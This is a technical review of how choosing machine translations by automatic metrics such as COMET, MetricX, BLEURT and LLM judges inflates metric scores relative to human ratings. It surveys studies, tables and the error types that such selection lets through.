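| BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 86.82 | 1.43 | 42.99 | 44.34 |

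Selecting with COMET-22 raises the COMET-22 score by 1.16 points. According to *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), which relates score differences to human preferences, a gain of more than one point would normally mean that people prefer the better-scoring system over 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that this figure is probably too high when COMET-22 is also used for selection. One reason for doubt is that BLEURT falls from 72.89 to 72.55. Selecting with BLEURT, in turn, slightly lowers COMET-22. But CometKiwi-22, xCOMET-XL and MetricX-23 improve when either metric is used for selection.

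The conflict between COMET-22 and BLEURT appears in only one of the four language pairs, English to Chinese. Even there it nearly disappears with 50 candidates, when selecting with COMET-22 gives a BLEURT score of 72.88, practically the same as greedy decoding. For English to German, selecting with COMET-22 raises BLEURT by about one point, from 71.87 to 72.86. The loss on chrF is much more consistent, appearing in all four language pairs and also when the larger Tower-v2-70B is the translation model.

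Going from 20 to 50 candidates did not make the metrics diverge further. When COMET-22 was used to select translations, COMET-22 itself rose from 88.38 to 88.72, BLEURT from 72.55 to 72.88 and chrF from 39.75 to 40.35. A bigger pool is more likely to contain a translation that the metric overrates, but in MBR decoding each extra candidate also serves as a pseudo-reference, which makes the average score less noisy. At this size, the reduction in noise may outweigh the greater risk of selecting an overrated translation.

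Selecting with a lexical metric achieved very little. In the 20-candidate experiment, selecting with BLEU even lowered BLEU, from 44.46 to 44.34. Selecting with chrF from Gemini's larger pools worked a little better, improving all the learned metrics slightly. A gain can therefore appear on every learned metric and still be too small to matter.

### Disagreement on single segments

Selection could change every translation a little or some translations a lot, and a system's average score would not show which. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared COMET-22 and chrF segment by segment for English to Chinese. As a control, they improved the system without using a metric to choose outputs, by replacing Tower-v2-7B with Tower-v2-70B and decoding greedily with both. After this change, the two metrics moved in the same direction on more than 70% of segments.

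When the improvement came from selecting with COMET-22, the two metrics moved in the same direction on about 63% of segments, only moderately less often than in the control. COMET-22 rose while chrF fell on about 33% of segments, which made up nearly all the disagreements. This minority of segments is why the two metrics' averages moved in opposite directions.

Pombal and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the changes in COMET-22 and chrF. In this fit, COMET-22 rises by almost 2 points on segments where chrF stays the same. The overall gain was smaller, at 1.16, because COMET-22 gained less on segments where chrF fell. Selecting with BLEURT slightly lowered the average COMET-22 score but still shifted COMET-22 upwards relative to chrF, though less strongly. They take this as evidence that a metric correlated with the selecting metric is still biased, but less so than the selecting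 metric itself.

The control compares two greedy systems, whereas the translations in question were selected from random samples using a metric. Some of the shift could therefore come from sampling itself, which produces less predictable wording than greedy decoding. Comparing greedy decoding with a randomly chosen candidate would separate the effect of sampling from that of selection.

### Selecting with a language model as judge

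Developers increasingly use large language models to grade text, and these judges can also select translations. Pombal and colleagues tried two of them, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, on Chinese-to-English translation. Prometheus 2 is an open model trained to evaluate other models' output. InstructScore lists the errors it finds and gives a negative score, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Selected with | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET-22 | chrF |
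|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (greedy) | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |
| COMET-22 | 3.58 | −5.83 | 82.32 | 48.87 |

Selecting translations with Prometheus 2 raises its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowers COMET-22 from 81.58 to 80.78. Selecting with InstructScore likewise improves its own score and lowers COMET-22. Selecting with either judge also improves the other's score, but much less. Selecting with Prometheus 2 improves InstructScore by 0.08, about 7% of the 1.21 gained by selecting with InstructScore itself. Selecting with InstructScore improves the Prometheus 2 score by 23% of the gain from selecting with Prometheus 2.

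Selecting with COMET-22, by contrast, slightly improves both judges' scores. All three kinds of selection therefore score higher than greedy decoding when evaluated by the judges, but only selection with COMET-22 scores higher when evaluated by COMET-22. Replacing a conventional metric with a language model does not remove the problem of using the same measure for selection and evaluation.

### What does a fall in chrF mean?

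A fall in a lexical metric may only reflect correct rewording, but the falls here are large. When MetricX-23 is used to select translations in the Gemini experiment, sentence-level BLEU drops from 26.4 to 18.1, or by almost a third. Translation edit rate (TER), the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, rises from 63.4 to 75.7 per 100 reference words. Selecting with chrF gave a chrF score of 58.6, above that of greedy decoding, so the pools did contain candidates closer to the references.

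chrF correlates positively with the learned metrics. Pombal and colleagues compared different translations of the same source sentence, as selection does, and found that chrF had a correlation of 0.67 with COMET-22, 0.51 with MetricX-23 and 0.29 with MetricX-QE. Selecting translations with any of these three metrics should therefore raise chrF.

It probably does, when the comparison is with an average candidate. If the scores follow the normal model and ρ is the correlation between metrics A and B within a pool, then

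$$\text{gain on } B \text{ when } A \text{ selects} = \rho \times \text{gain on } B \text{ when } B \text{ selects}$$

Both gains are measured from the average candidate. The published tables show gains over the greedy translation, which usually scores well above that average. Suppose that selecting with chrF raises chrF by 10 points over the average candidate, and that the greedy translation is 8.6 points above the average. Selecting with chrF then beats greedy decoding by 1.4 points, as in the Gemini experiment. Selecting with a metric whose correlation with chrF is 0.67 raises chrF by 6.7 points over the average candidate, so the result is 1.9 points below greedy decoding.

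The figures of 10 and 8.6 are invented, and the correlations come from different translations. Still, the result matches the 1.9-point fall in chrF that Kovacs and colleagues found when selecting with COMET-22. Selecting with MetricX-23 and MetricX-QE, which are less closely correlated, lowered chrF by 6.9 and 7.9 points. The formula predicts this order, but the invented figures would give smaller falls. A fall in chrF may therefore partly reflect how close greedy translations already are to the reference.

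The same reasoning applies to learned metrics. When selecting translations with MetricX-23 lowers the COMET-22 score by 0.3 points, the two metrics may still agree on most of the pool. The greedy translation may start with a larger advantage on COMET-22 than selection with MetricX-23 can make up.

A fall in chrF should also worry a developer less if chrF tracks human judgement poorly. Kovacs and colleagues calculated rank correlations between metric scores and MQM ratings for the translations in their human evaluation. For Chinese to English, the correlation was 0.044 for chrF and 0.278 for xCOMET-XXL. Leaving ties aside, chrF put about 52% of pairs in the same order as the raters, barely better than chance, and xCOMET-XXL about 64%. The gap was smaller in some other languages, and for English to Hausa chrF did better than COMET-22, at 0.083 against 0.062. Most of the rated translations had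 been selected using metrics, so these figures may not hold for ordinary samples.

A fall in chrF is therefore weak evidence of worse translations, especially in language pairs where chrF correlates poorly with human ratings. It still shouldn't be ignored, because a rise in a learned metric may come from errors it shares with the selecting metric. Pombal and colleagues suggest that lexical metrics may be biased against the selecting metric, but they leave open how much of the disagreement is bias and how much is a real difference in quality. If learned metrics overstate the effect of selection and lexical metrics understate it, the true effect of selecting with MetricX-23 is somewhere between a gain of 3.2 points on xCOMET-XXL and a loss of 6.9 on chrF, so the selected translations could be better or worse than greedy ones.

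## Do human raters prefer the selected translations?

Human raters sometimes prefer translations selected with a single learned metric, but much less consistently than the metrics do. In 2021, professional translators found fewer errors in English-to-German translations selected with BLEURT than in beam search output. In 2024, Kovacs and colleagues found no general advantage over greedy decoding, and several cases in which selection did harm. The main studies used different translation models, metrics and baselines:

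| Study | Translation model | Selecting metric | Candidates | Baseline | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues | transformer, one language pair at a time | BLEURT and others (MBR) | 1,000 | beam search | MQM |
| *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* | small and large transformers | COMET-20 (MBR), COMET-QE (reranking) | 50 (MBR), 200 (reranking) | beam search | 1–5 scale, MQM |
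| Kovacs and colleagues | Gemini 1.0 Pro | several (MBR and reranking) | 128 | greedy decoding | MQM |
| *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* | Qwen2.5, five sizes | CometKiwi-22 (reranking) | up to 1,024 | one random sample | ESA |

### Selection against beam search

Freitag and colleagues trained their model on about 57 million sentence pairs and drew the candidates by unrestricted sampling. They selected translations using BLEU, chrF, two versions of BLEURT, and YiSi, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words but is not trained on human ratings. Nine professional translators, four for English to German and five for German to English, marked the errors while able to see the surrounding document. They also rated a human translation. Lower MQM scores in the table are better.

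| Translation | BLEURT v0.2, En–De | BLEU, En–De | MQM, En–De | BLEURT v0.2, De–En | MQM, De–En |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| human | 75.6 | 31.5 | 0.388 | 75.4 | 0.447 |
| beam search | 71.6 | 34.3 | 2.030 | 75.2 | 0.345 |
| selected with BLEU | 70.5 | 34.7 | 1.855 | 75.0 | 0.323 |
| selected with chrF | 71.4 | 34.2 | 2.139 | 75.3 | 0.380 |
| selected with YiSi | 71.6 | 34.2 | 2.445 | 75.1 | 0.307 |
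| selected with BLEURT v0.1 | 77.1 | 29.2 | 1.571 | 77.3 | 0.302 |
| selected with BLEURT v0.2 | 79.0 | 25.4 | 1.661 | 78.2 | 0.272 |

For English to German, selecting translations with either version of BLEURT cut the error score by roughly a fifth, a significant improvement. Yet selecting with BLEURT v0.2 lowered BLEU by almost 9 points, so a developer relying on BLEU would have rejected a better system.

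Selection improved both BLEURT scores and human ratings, but by different amounts. Compared with beam search, the human translation scored 4.0 points higher on BLEURT v0.2, and the translations selected with that metric scored 7.4 points higher. Selection therefore covered 185% of the distance from beam search to the human translation on BLEURT, but 22% in the human ratings. These percentages are rough, since a point may not mean the same all along either scale, but the two rankings clearly conflict. The selected translations scored above the human one on BLEURT, while the raters found more than four times as much error in them. BLEURT ranked the human translation correctly against beam search, but not against the selected translations.

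For German to English, none of the improvements was significant. Beam search output already had a lower error score than the human translation, which left little room for improvement. The best selected output reduced the score by 0.073, equivalent to about one fewer minor error per 14 sentences.

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* compared MBR decoding with QE reranking. The large models came from a winning entry at WMT 2019, and the small ones were each trained on just over 200,000 examples. Annotators rated the translations from 1 (no overlap in meaning with the source) to 5 (perfect). The table shows the changes from beam search, with COMET-20 and BLEURT multiplied by 100. An asterisk marks a significant improvement in the human rating.

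| Model and language pair | Selection | COMET-20 | BLEURT | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large, English–German | COMET-QE reranking | +2.2 | +0.8 | −6.2 | −0.09 |
| large, English–Russian | COMET-QE reranking | +8.5 | +1.8 | −3.5 | −0.37 |
| small, English–German | COMET-QE reranking | +10.4 | +2.1 | −1.7 | −0.01 |
| small, English–French | COMET-QE reranking | +7.4 | +1.0 | −2.5 | −0.29 |
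| large, English–German | MBR with COMET-20 | +5.6 | +1.0 | −3.0 | −0.01 |
| large, English–Russian | MBR with COMET-20 | +8.8 | +1.4 | −0.2 | +0.04 |
| small, English–German | MBR with COMET-20 | +14.5 | +2.5 | +0.3 | +0.11* |
| small, English–French | MBR with COMET-20 | +13.2 | +1.8 | −0.4 | +0.13* |

Reranking with COMET-QE did not improve the human rating for any of the eight systems, and in two cases the rating fell by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. COMET-20 and BLEURT scores rose for all eight. The COMET-20 gains are unsurprising because it is closely related to COMET-QE, but BLEURT comes from a different developer and was not used in the selection. Checking with another learned metric, the usual safeguard, would therefore have shown an improvement for every system, including those whose human ratings fell.

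BLEU fell in all four cases of COMET-QE reranking, so here it was the better warning sign. But in the experiment by Freitag and colleagues, BLEU fell sharply even though the translations really did improve.

For the large models, the study also collected MQM ratings, converted to a scale on which higher is better. COMET-QE reranking lowered the score from 95.66 to 93.47 for English to German and from 79.78 to 76.25 for English to Russian. Major errors in the German translations rose from 139 to 204. MBR decoding with COMET-20 lowered the German score to 94.38 and raised the Russian one to 83.65, though the Russian gain was not significant. The study's overall conclusion in favour of selecting by quality therefore depends partly on its other methods, which combined several metrics.

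Later work used epsilon sampling to give MBR decoding better candidate translations. In *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (2023), Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes reported that this combination significantly outperformed beam search in human evaluations across four language pairs.

### Selection against greedy decoding

Kovacs and colleagues again tested whether raters prefer the selected translations, with a large language model as the translator. For each of six language pairs, raters marked errors under MQM in translations of 400 source segments. The same rater scored every version of a segment, so differences in strictness between raters did not favour either the greedy translation or the selected ones.

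Selecting with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases the selected translations were significantly worse:

- MetricX for Chinese to English;
- MetricX-QE for English to Malayalam;
- IndicCOMET, a version of COMET for Indian languages, for English to Malayalam;
- AfriCOMET-QE, the QE version of AfriCOMET, for English to Swahili.

Learned metrics nevertheless scored these translations above the greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues conclude that learned metrics overestimate the quality of MBR output, even output selected with a different learned metric. The normal model predicts this for metrics that share errors. Kovacs and colleagues also found that raters preferred translations selected with several metrics to those selected with one.

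MetricX-23 overestimated the gain from using it to select translations. In the automatic evaluation, its predicted error fell by about 0.9 points per segment, equivalent to nearly one minor error on the MQM scale. But the raters found no general improvement, and they judged the Chinese-to-English translations to be worse.

### Larger pools and larger models

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* used much larger pools. "Test-time scaling" means spending more computation when using a model instead of training a bigger one. Five Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (3B to 72B), each generated 1,024 translations of every sentence in texts from WMT 2024. The study then used CometKiwi-22 to pick the best translation from pools of increasing size.

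Four bilingual annotators rated the English-to-Japanese translations with ESA, where higher scores are better. They rated 50 randomly chosen segments for each model size, but only for pools of 1 and 1,024.

| Model | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.53 |
| 7B | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.76 |
| 14B | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.62 |
| 32B | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.88 |
| 72B | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.16 |
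| human reference | 73.49 | | |

The raters preferred the selected translations at every model size, but the gain was much smaller for the three largest models. With 1,024 candidates, each model's selected translations also beat single samples from the next size up. The 3B model's selected translations still did worse than single samples from the 32B and 72B models.

The baseline is one random sample drawn at full temperature, so the model's probabilities were not sharpened to favour likely words. Greedy decoding usually produces a better translation, especially with a small model. The table therefore shows that CometKiwi-22 can separate good candidates from bad ones, but not whether the selected translation is better than the one a user would ordinarily get.

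The smaller gains are also uncertain, and the study reports no significance test. If individual ESA scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 50 segments would have a standard error of 2.8, and the difference between two independent averages would have a standard error of 4.0. Gains of 5 or 6 points could then be due to chance. Rating the same segments in both conditions would reduce this error, depending on how closely the paired scores agree. Results for the two smallest models also suggest some noise, since a single sample from the 7B model averaged slightly lower than one from the 3B model, although its median was higher.

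The study used automatic metrics to follow the gains at intermediate pool sizes. These are its results for English to Chinese, with lower scores better on MetricX:

| Model | Candidates | xCOMET | MetricX | ReMedy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 1 | 70.94 | 3.50 | 62.55 | 30.4 |
| 3B | 8 | 74.72 | 2.84 | 65.25 | 31.7 |
| 3B | 1,024 | 77.70 | 2.58 | 65.82 | 31.7 |
| 72B | 1 | 77.33 | 2.53 | 67.33 | 40.6 |
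| 72B | 8 | 79.46 | 2.27 | 67.96 | 40.9 |
| 72B | 1,024 | 80.90 | 2.14 | 68.04 | 40.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first eight candidates. For the 3B model, they produce 83% of ReMedy's total gain but only 56% of xCOMET's. For the 72B model, the shares are 89% and 60%. Under the normal model, every metric would reach the same share, about 44%, because each gains a fixed fraction of the optimised metric's gain. In the real scores, the later gains carry over to xCOMET better than to ReMedy. This could be because xCOMET shares errors with CometKiwi-22, which is from the same family, or because ReMedy isn't sensitive enough to differences between translations that are all fairly good. Human ratings of the best-of-8 translations would help to distinguish these explanations.

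Average BLEU and chrF++ scores across the six high-resource language pairs (those with plentiful training text) rose as the pool grew to about 16 to 32 candidate translations, then declined slightly with larger pools. The study uses its human ratings to argue that these metrics underestimate the benefit of selection.

To compare selection's gains in human ratings with its gains in metric scores, the next table gives each gain as a share of the gap between a single sample from a small model and one from the 72B model. The metric figures are for Chinese and the ratings are for Japanese, so only large differences between them mean much.

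| Model | xCOMET | MetricX | ReMedy | Human ESA | chrF++ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, best of 1,024 | 106% | 95% | 68% | 70% | 14% | 13% |
| 7B, best of 1,024 | 148% | 139% | 88% | 92% | 19% | 4% |

With selection, the 3B model scored slightly higher on xCOMET than the 72B model did without it. In the human ratings, selection closed 70% of the gap between the two models. This gain is larger than the lexical metrics show, smaller than xCOMET and MetricX show, and close to the gain on ReMedy.

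In the study's seventh language pair, English to Icelandic, all the learned metrics rose steadily with the size of the pool, while chrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest. The models had begun to mix Chinese into their Icelandic, and CometKiwi-22 gave the mixture higher scores. In one example, a single sample of garbled Icelandic scored 0.30. The best of 256, still garbled but with a long Chinese passage in the middle, scored 0.41. The best of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80. This is an example of extremal Goodhart in a practical system. Nobody rated the Icelandic translations, but this last one would be useless to an Icelandic reader, even though it conveyed the meaning of the English quite well.

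### Does a stronger baseline explain the conflict?

Selection helps less when the baseline is already good. In the experiment by Freitag and colleagues, it helped significantly for English to German, where beam search was far behind the human translation, but not for German to English, where beam search matched or beat the human translation. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, MBR decoding significantly improved ratings for the small models but not for the large ones. The Qwen2.5 gains shrank from more than 16 points for the two smallest models to about 5 for the largest. Greedy output from Gemini 1.0 Pro is probably harder to beat than beam search on a small transformer.

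A better translation model also tends to produce candidates that are closer together in quality, which makes them harder to choose between. In the earlier normal example, suppose that the spread of true quality halves, so that its variance falls from 1 to 0.25, and that the greedy translation's lead over the average candidate halves from 2 units to 1, while the metrics' errors stay as large as before. With 128 candidates, the changes from greedy decoding to the selected translation are:

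| Measured by | Original spread | Half the spread |
|---|---|---|
| optimised metric | +1.67 | +1.90 |
| checking metric | +0.75 | +0.74 |
| true quality | −0.17 | −0.42 |

Selection now does more than twice as much harm, yet it produces a larger gain on the optimised metric and almost the same gain as before on the checking metric. This happens because quality accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the optimised metric's scores, down from a half, so a high score mostly reflects error. A metric can therefore keep showing sizeable gains as translation models improve, even though selection has stopped helping.

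The published results do not always follow this pattern. The small English-to-French model's baseline rating of 3.92 was already close to the reference's 4.00, yet MBR decoding still gained 0.13. The large English-to-Russian model was much further behind the reference, at 3.62 against 4.07, and gained only 0.04. Besides differing in strength, the small and large models translated different kinds of text and produced their candidates differently.

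A strong baseline cannot explain all the losses. COMET-QE reranking also failed with the small models, even though MBR decoding easily beat their beam search output. Gemini probably translates less well into Malayalam and Swahili than into English, yet three of the four significant losses found by Kovacs and colleagues were in those two languages.

### Other explanations

The choice of metric matters. With the same small models and the same annotators, MBR decoding with COMET-20 improved the ratings and COMET-QE reranking did not. One possible reason is that MBR decoding compares each candidate with the others, so a strange one can score poorly. But Kovacs and colleagues found significant losses with both methods. IndicCOMET and AfriCOMET-QE, which were built for the target languages, didn't prevent these losses either.

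Learned metrics might also choose badly on kinds of text that their training data did not cover. Kovacs and colleagues considered this explanation, called domain mismatch, and found no clear effect. Domain mismatch also does not easily explain the Chinese-to-English result. Those texts came from WMT 2023, and MetricX-23 was trained on ratings of earlier WMT translations, yet selecting with MetricX made the translations significantly worse.

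A test on 400 segments can miss a small improvement. If the difference between two translations' MQM scores has a standard deviation of 5 across segments, the average difference has a standard error of 0.25. It would then usually need to be about 0.5 points or more to reach significance at the 5% level. Freitag and colleagues found gains of 0.37 and 0.46 with BLEURT, which a test of this size could easily miss. An 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 would require about 1,200 segments.

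Limited statistical power explains the gap between the raters and MetricX much less well. Under the same assumption, the 0.9-point improvement that MetricX-23 implied would be more than three standard errors, so 400 segments should have been enough to detect it. Low power also makes significant losses harder to detect, yet Kovacs and colleagues found four. When there is no real difference, a two-sided test at the 5% level shows a significant loss in about one in 40 comparisons, so four would be expected by chance only in about 160 comparisons.

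Using one rater per segment similarly adds noise to the comparison without favouring greedy decoding. The rater may overlook an error in one version and mark it in another, and no second rating averages out the mistake. Raters could produce a systematic loss for the selected translations only if they shared a preference, such as one for the more predictable wording of greedy translations. The translators who rated the BLEURT selections showed no such preference. They found fewer errors in those sentences than in the beam search output, even though the model assigned the selections far lower probability.

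## Which errors does selection let through?

Selection lets through the errors that a metric penalises too lightly. The best documented are wrong numbers, misspelled names, and fluent sentences that change the meaning of the source. Light penalties do more damage in selection than in ordinary evaluation, because a pool of samples contains many faulty candidates and selection removes only those with faults the metric penalises enough.

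Suppose that 30% of a model's samples contain a clumsy phrase, which the metric penalises heavily, and 15% contain a wrong number, which it ignores. If the two faults occur independently, almost every pool of 128 has plenty of candidates without the clumsy phrase, and one of those will win. But the winner still has a 15% chance of containing a wrong number. Greedy decoding, which avoids unlikely words, might produce a clumsy phrase in 20% of sentences and a wrong number in 5%. If raters count the phrase as a minor error and the number as a major one, the expected MQM scores are:

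- greedy: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.45
- selected: 0 × 1 + 0.15 × 5 = 0.75

The selected translations read better but contain more errors, and the metric's score reflects only the improvement in readability. A small penalty for wrong numbers would bring the share of selected translations that contain one below 15%, though a candidate with a wrong number could still score highest because of slightly better wording elsewhere. The share can also rise above 15% if wrong numbers tend to occur alongside something the metric rewards.

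### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this effect to look for faults in COMET. They trained small translation models for German to English and English to German, and drew 100 unrestricted samples for each of about 1,000 sentences per direction. They then ran MBR decoding with BLEU, chrF++ and two versions of COMET, one trained on single-score ratings (COMET-20) and a 2021 version trained on MQM scores.

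In one German sentence, a musician called Green leaves his band in 1970. chrF++ selected a translation with the right year, while COMET selected one with 1980, although most of the samples had the year right. In another sentence, COMET selected a translation that misspelled the name of Algeria's president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene".

To see how common such errors were, the researchers wrote a script that compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and personal names with those in the reference. The script computes an F1 score, which falls when an expected item is missing or an unexpected one appears. Legitimate changes, such as "3 pm" to "15:00", also lower the score, so the researchers checked every flagged number in the MBR outputs by hand. About 3% of numbers were false alarms, regardless of which metric was used for selection. The last column of the table gives the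 share of numbers that were actually wrong, counting both missing and unexpected ones.

| Translation | Numbers, De–En | Numbers, En–De | Names, De–En | Names, En–De | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 | |
| beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | |
| selected with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 | 4.4% |
| selected with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 | 4.6% |
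| selected with COMET-20 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 | 7.2% |
| selected with COMET (2021, MQM) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 16.6% |

Beam search preserved numbers as well as the human translators did. Selection with BLEU or chrF++ did worse, probably because random samples contain more wrong numbers. Selection with COMET produced still more errors. The version trained on MQM scores let through more than twice as many wrong numbers as COMET-20, so training on better human ratings did not fix the problem.

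A second test measured how strongly COMET-20 penalises such errors. Amrhein and Sennrich took a human translation, changed one detail, and recorded how much its average score against the 100 samples fell. They altered single digits or whole numbers, and made the same kinds of change to names and ordinary nouns. They then repeated the test, altering beam search output instead and using two human translations as the references.

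| Altered item | Fall in score, samples as references | Fall in score, human references |
|---|---|---|
| number | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| name | 0.068 | 0.123 |
| ordinary noun | 0.232 | 0.360 |

COMET-20 penalised changes to nouns about six times as heavily as changes to numbers, even though a misspelled noun seldom misleads a reader. With human references the ratio was still more than five to one, so poor pseudo-references cannot be the main cause. The number penalty is also small compared with ordinary variation between good translations, since two human versions of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, three times the penalty.

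This explains why an earlier test was reassuring. In the WMT 2021 metrics task, COMET mostly preferred a correct translation to one with swapped numbers. A small penalty is enough to decide between two otherwise equally good sentences, but candidates in a sampled pool differ in many ways at once, so other differences can outweigh it.

Amrhein and Sennrich tried to repair COMET-20 by retraining it. They added about 61,000 copies with a corrupted number or name to some 640,000 rated translations, and lowered the rating of each copy by up to 0.8 standard deviations. With the largest reduction, number scores rose from 90.3 to 92.7 for German to English and from 89.1 to 90.2 for English to German. Name scores for English to German rose from 54.2 to 60.5. In each column of the first table, the retrained metric still scored below the better of the two lexical metrics. Its agreement with human rankings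 of whole systems hardly changed, so this standard test of a metric would not have revealed the fault or the partial repair.

### Have later metrics fixed this?

These findings cover only metrics from 2020 and 2021, one language pair, and a translation model that was weak even then. Later tests show progress on some kinds of error, but no general solution.

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2023) tested newer metrics, including MetricX-23, xCOMET and CometKiwi, on about 36,000 pairs of translations in 146 language pairs. Each pair contains a good translation and one with a known error, and the metric should score the good one higher. No metric did best on every type of error. Of the metrics entered in both 2022 and 2023, some improved and others got worse, and even those that improved got worse on certain errors. Added content, meaning only partly conveyed, factual mistakes and output in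 the wrong language were among the hardest errors to detect. Wrong-language output is also the error CometKiwi-22 missed when it chose Chinese text while selecting Icelandic translations.

Attempts to improve COMET also had uneven results. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) tried several ways of adding lexical information or extra training data to the metric, and only two variants beat ordinary COMET overall on the ACES pairs. chrF seemed to do better than the other metrics on text wholly or partly in the wrong language.

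A metric that passes such tests may still select badly. The two translations in a pair usually differ in little except the error, which is also why COMET passed the swapped-number test in 2021. Passing shows that the metric penalises the error, but not that the penalty is large enough to outweigh differences in style.

Mistranslated slang is a more recent example. In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts and had people rate them from 0 to 3. In one post, the writer uses the word for "metre" as slang for money to ask how much something cost. The literal translation, "how many meters of this did you buy?", scored 0.880 on xCOMET. Across the set, translations with severe errors averaged 0.743 on xCOMET, higher than the 0.568 for error-free ones. The gap was smaller on CometKiwi, at 0.569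 against 0.532.

Almost 30% of the translations scored above 0.7 on xCOMET, but raters gave them only 0 or 1. The researchers had balanced the set so that half of it was rated 0 or 1, which means xCOMET overrated more than half of the poor translations. However, the averages compare translations of different posts. Selection depends on how a metric ranks translations of the same post, where the reversal could be weaker or absent.

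### Better fluency, worse accuracy

Kovacs and colleagues used MQM categories to separate accuracy errors, such as mistranslations, from fluency errors, such as awkward grammar. Selecting with a single metric generally improved fluency in high-resource languages but worsened accuracy for most of the language pairs. One major accuracy error can cancel several small improvements in fluency, which helps explain why the raters had no general preference for the selected translations.

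They also split the results by type of text. In English-to-German news, accuracy errors rose from 0.65 points per segment with greedy decoding to 1.63 with MetricX selection, an increase of 0.98 points, or about one extra major error in every five segments. But each type of text makes up only part of the 400 rated segments, and most of the differences within a type are not statistically significant. If the differences again have a standard deviation of 5 points, an increase of 0.98 in a subset of 100 segments would be right at the threshold of significance. With so many combinations of language, text type and metric, a few differences of this size would appear by chance. The overall decline in accuracy is therefore better evidence than any single figure in the breakdown.

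In one of their examples, the seller in the source text has not yet shipped an item and can ship it in the afternoon. Selection with either MetricX or xCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the item is not in stock. This reads naturally and would suit a conversation with a shop, but it misinforms the customer. The raters gave it 10 points of accuracy error, equivalent to two major errors. Ten such mistakes in a subset of 100 segments would account for the whole increase in the news texts.

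CometKiwi-23-XXL and COMET-22 both scored the "not in stock" version below the greedy translation. An independent check would have caught this mistake, but only in a sentence-by-sentence comparison, because many small gains in fluency can outweigh a few such errors in a system's average score.

### Would reading the source prevent these errors?

One possible cause is that MBR decoding with a reference-based metric rewards agreement among candidates. A mistake that many of them share can then look like the consensus. Suppose 60 of 100 samples misread a phrase and 40 get it right, and that the metric gives 0.9 to a pair with the same reading and 0.6 to a pair with different readings. Counting self-comparisons as 0.9, the averages are:

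- misreading: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78
- correct reading: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72

If most of the samples share a misreading, a translation containing it could well be selected, and a metric that ignores the source, such as MetricX-23, cannot correct it. But this is a weak explanation for errors that greedy decoding avoids. A misreading shared by most samples is often the model's most probable reading too, so greedy decoding would tend to repeat it.

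The known cases also count against agreement as the main cause. COMET selected a translation that dated Green's departure to 1980, but most of the samples had the correct year, 1970, so agreement favoured the right answer. *Breeding Machine Translations* (Jon and Bojar, 2023) also points out that MBR decoding is no longer a pure search for consensus when the metric takes the source as input, as COMET does. xCOMET-XXL does too, yet it selected the same "not in stock" translation as MetricX. A metric can have access to the source and still make too little use of it, as Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou found for reference-based metrics in general.

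Accuracy also declined when QE metrics were used for selection, according to the ratings collected by Kovacs and colleagues. Because these metrics compare a candidate only with the source, the decline is stronger evidence that the missing source isn't the main problem. A QE metric has to compare meaning across two languages, without a correct translation as a reference.

Jon and Bojar found signs of the same weakness in COMET-QE. For 150 Czech sentences, they used COMET-QE to select from a pool of 20 beam search candidates and 20 random samples. The COMET-QE score rose from 0.244 to 0.384 and BLEURT rose slightly, but BLEU fell from 30.1 to 29.5 and chrF from 56.6 to 55.7. They then went beyond selection, using a program that repeatedly replaced, added and deleted words in the candidates and kept the versions that scored best. They collected flawed sentences with high scores from the results,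 and COMET-QE was substantially less robust on these than the reference-based version of COMET.

Metrics do respond to accuracy errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, inserted errors into German and Chinese translations and found that accuracy errors affected the scores of MetricX-24, used as a QE metric, more than fluency errors did. These deliberate errors were probably easier to detect than a plausible sentence about stock. Accuracy was most likely lost because metrics detect obvious changes of meaning but miss subtle ones, which random sampling produces and greedy decoding often avoids. Access to the source would help only to the extent that a metric could use it to detect those subtle changes.

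### A preference for shorter translations

Length can also sway the choice between equally good candidates. Müller and Sennrich reported in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2021) that MBR output has a length bias that comes from the metric used to select it. Their work predates MBR decoding with most learned metrics. Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar bias in current QE metrics.

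They first joined up to five consecutive segments of professionally translated text, which they treated as free of errors. All six metrics gave the five-segment passages lower scores than the single segments. MetricX-24's scores fell by 4 to 8 points on a 100-point scale, as if the passages contained one or two minor errors. They traced this drop to the metric's training data, which contain few long passages without errors. When they retrained the metric to predict errors per unit of length, the bias shrank in passages of more than three segments. This bias can distort the filtering of training data, but it has little effect on selection, where every candidate translates the same passage.

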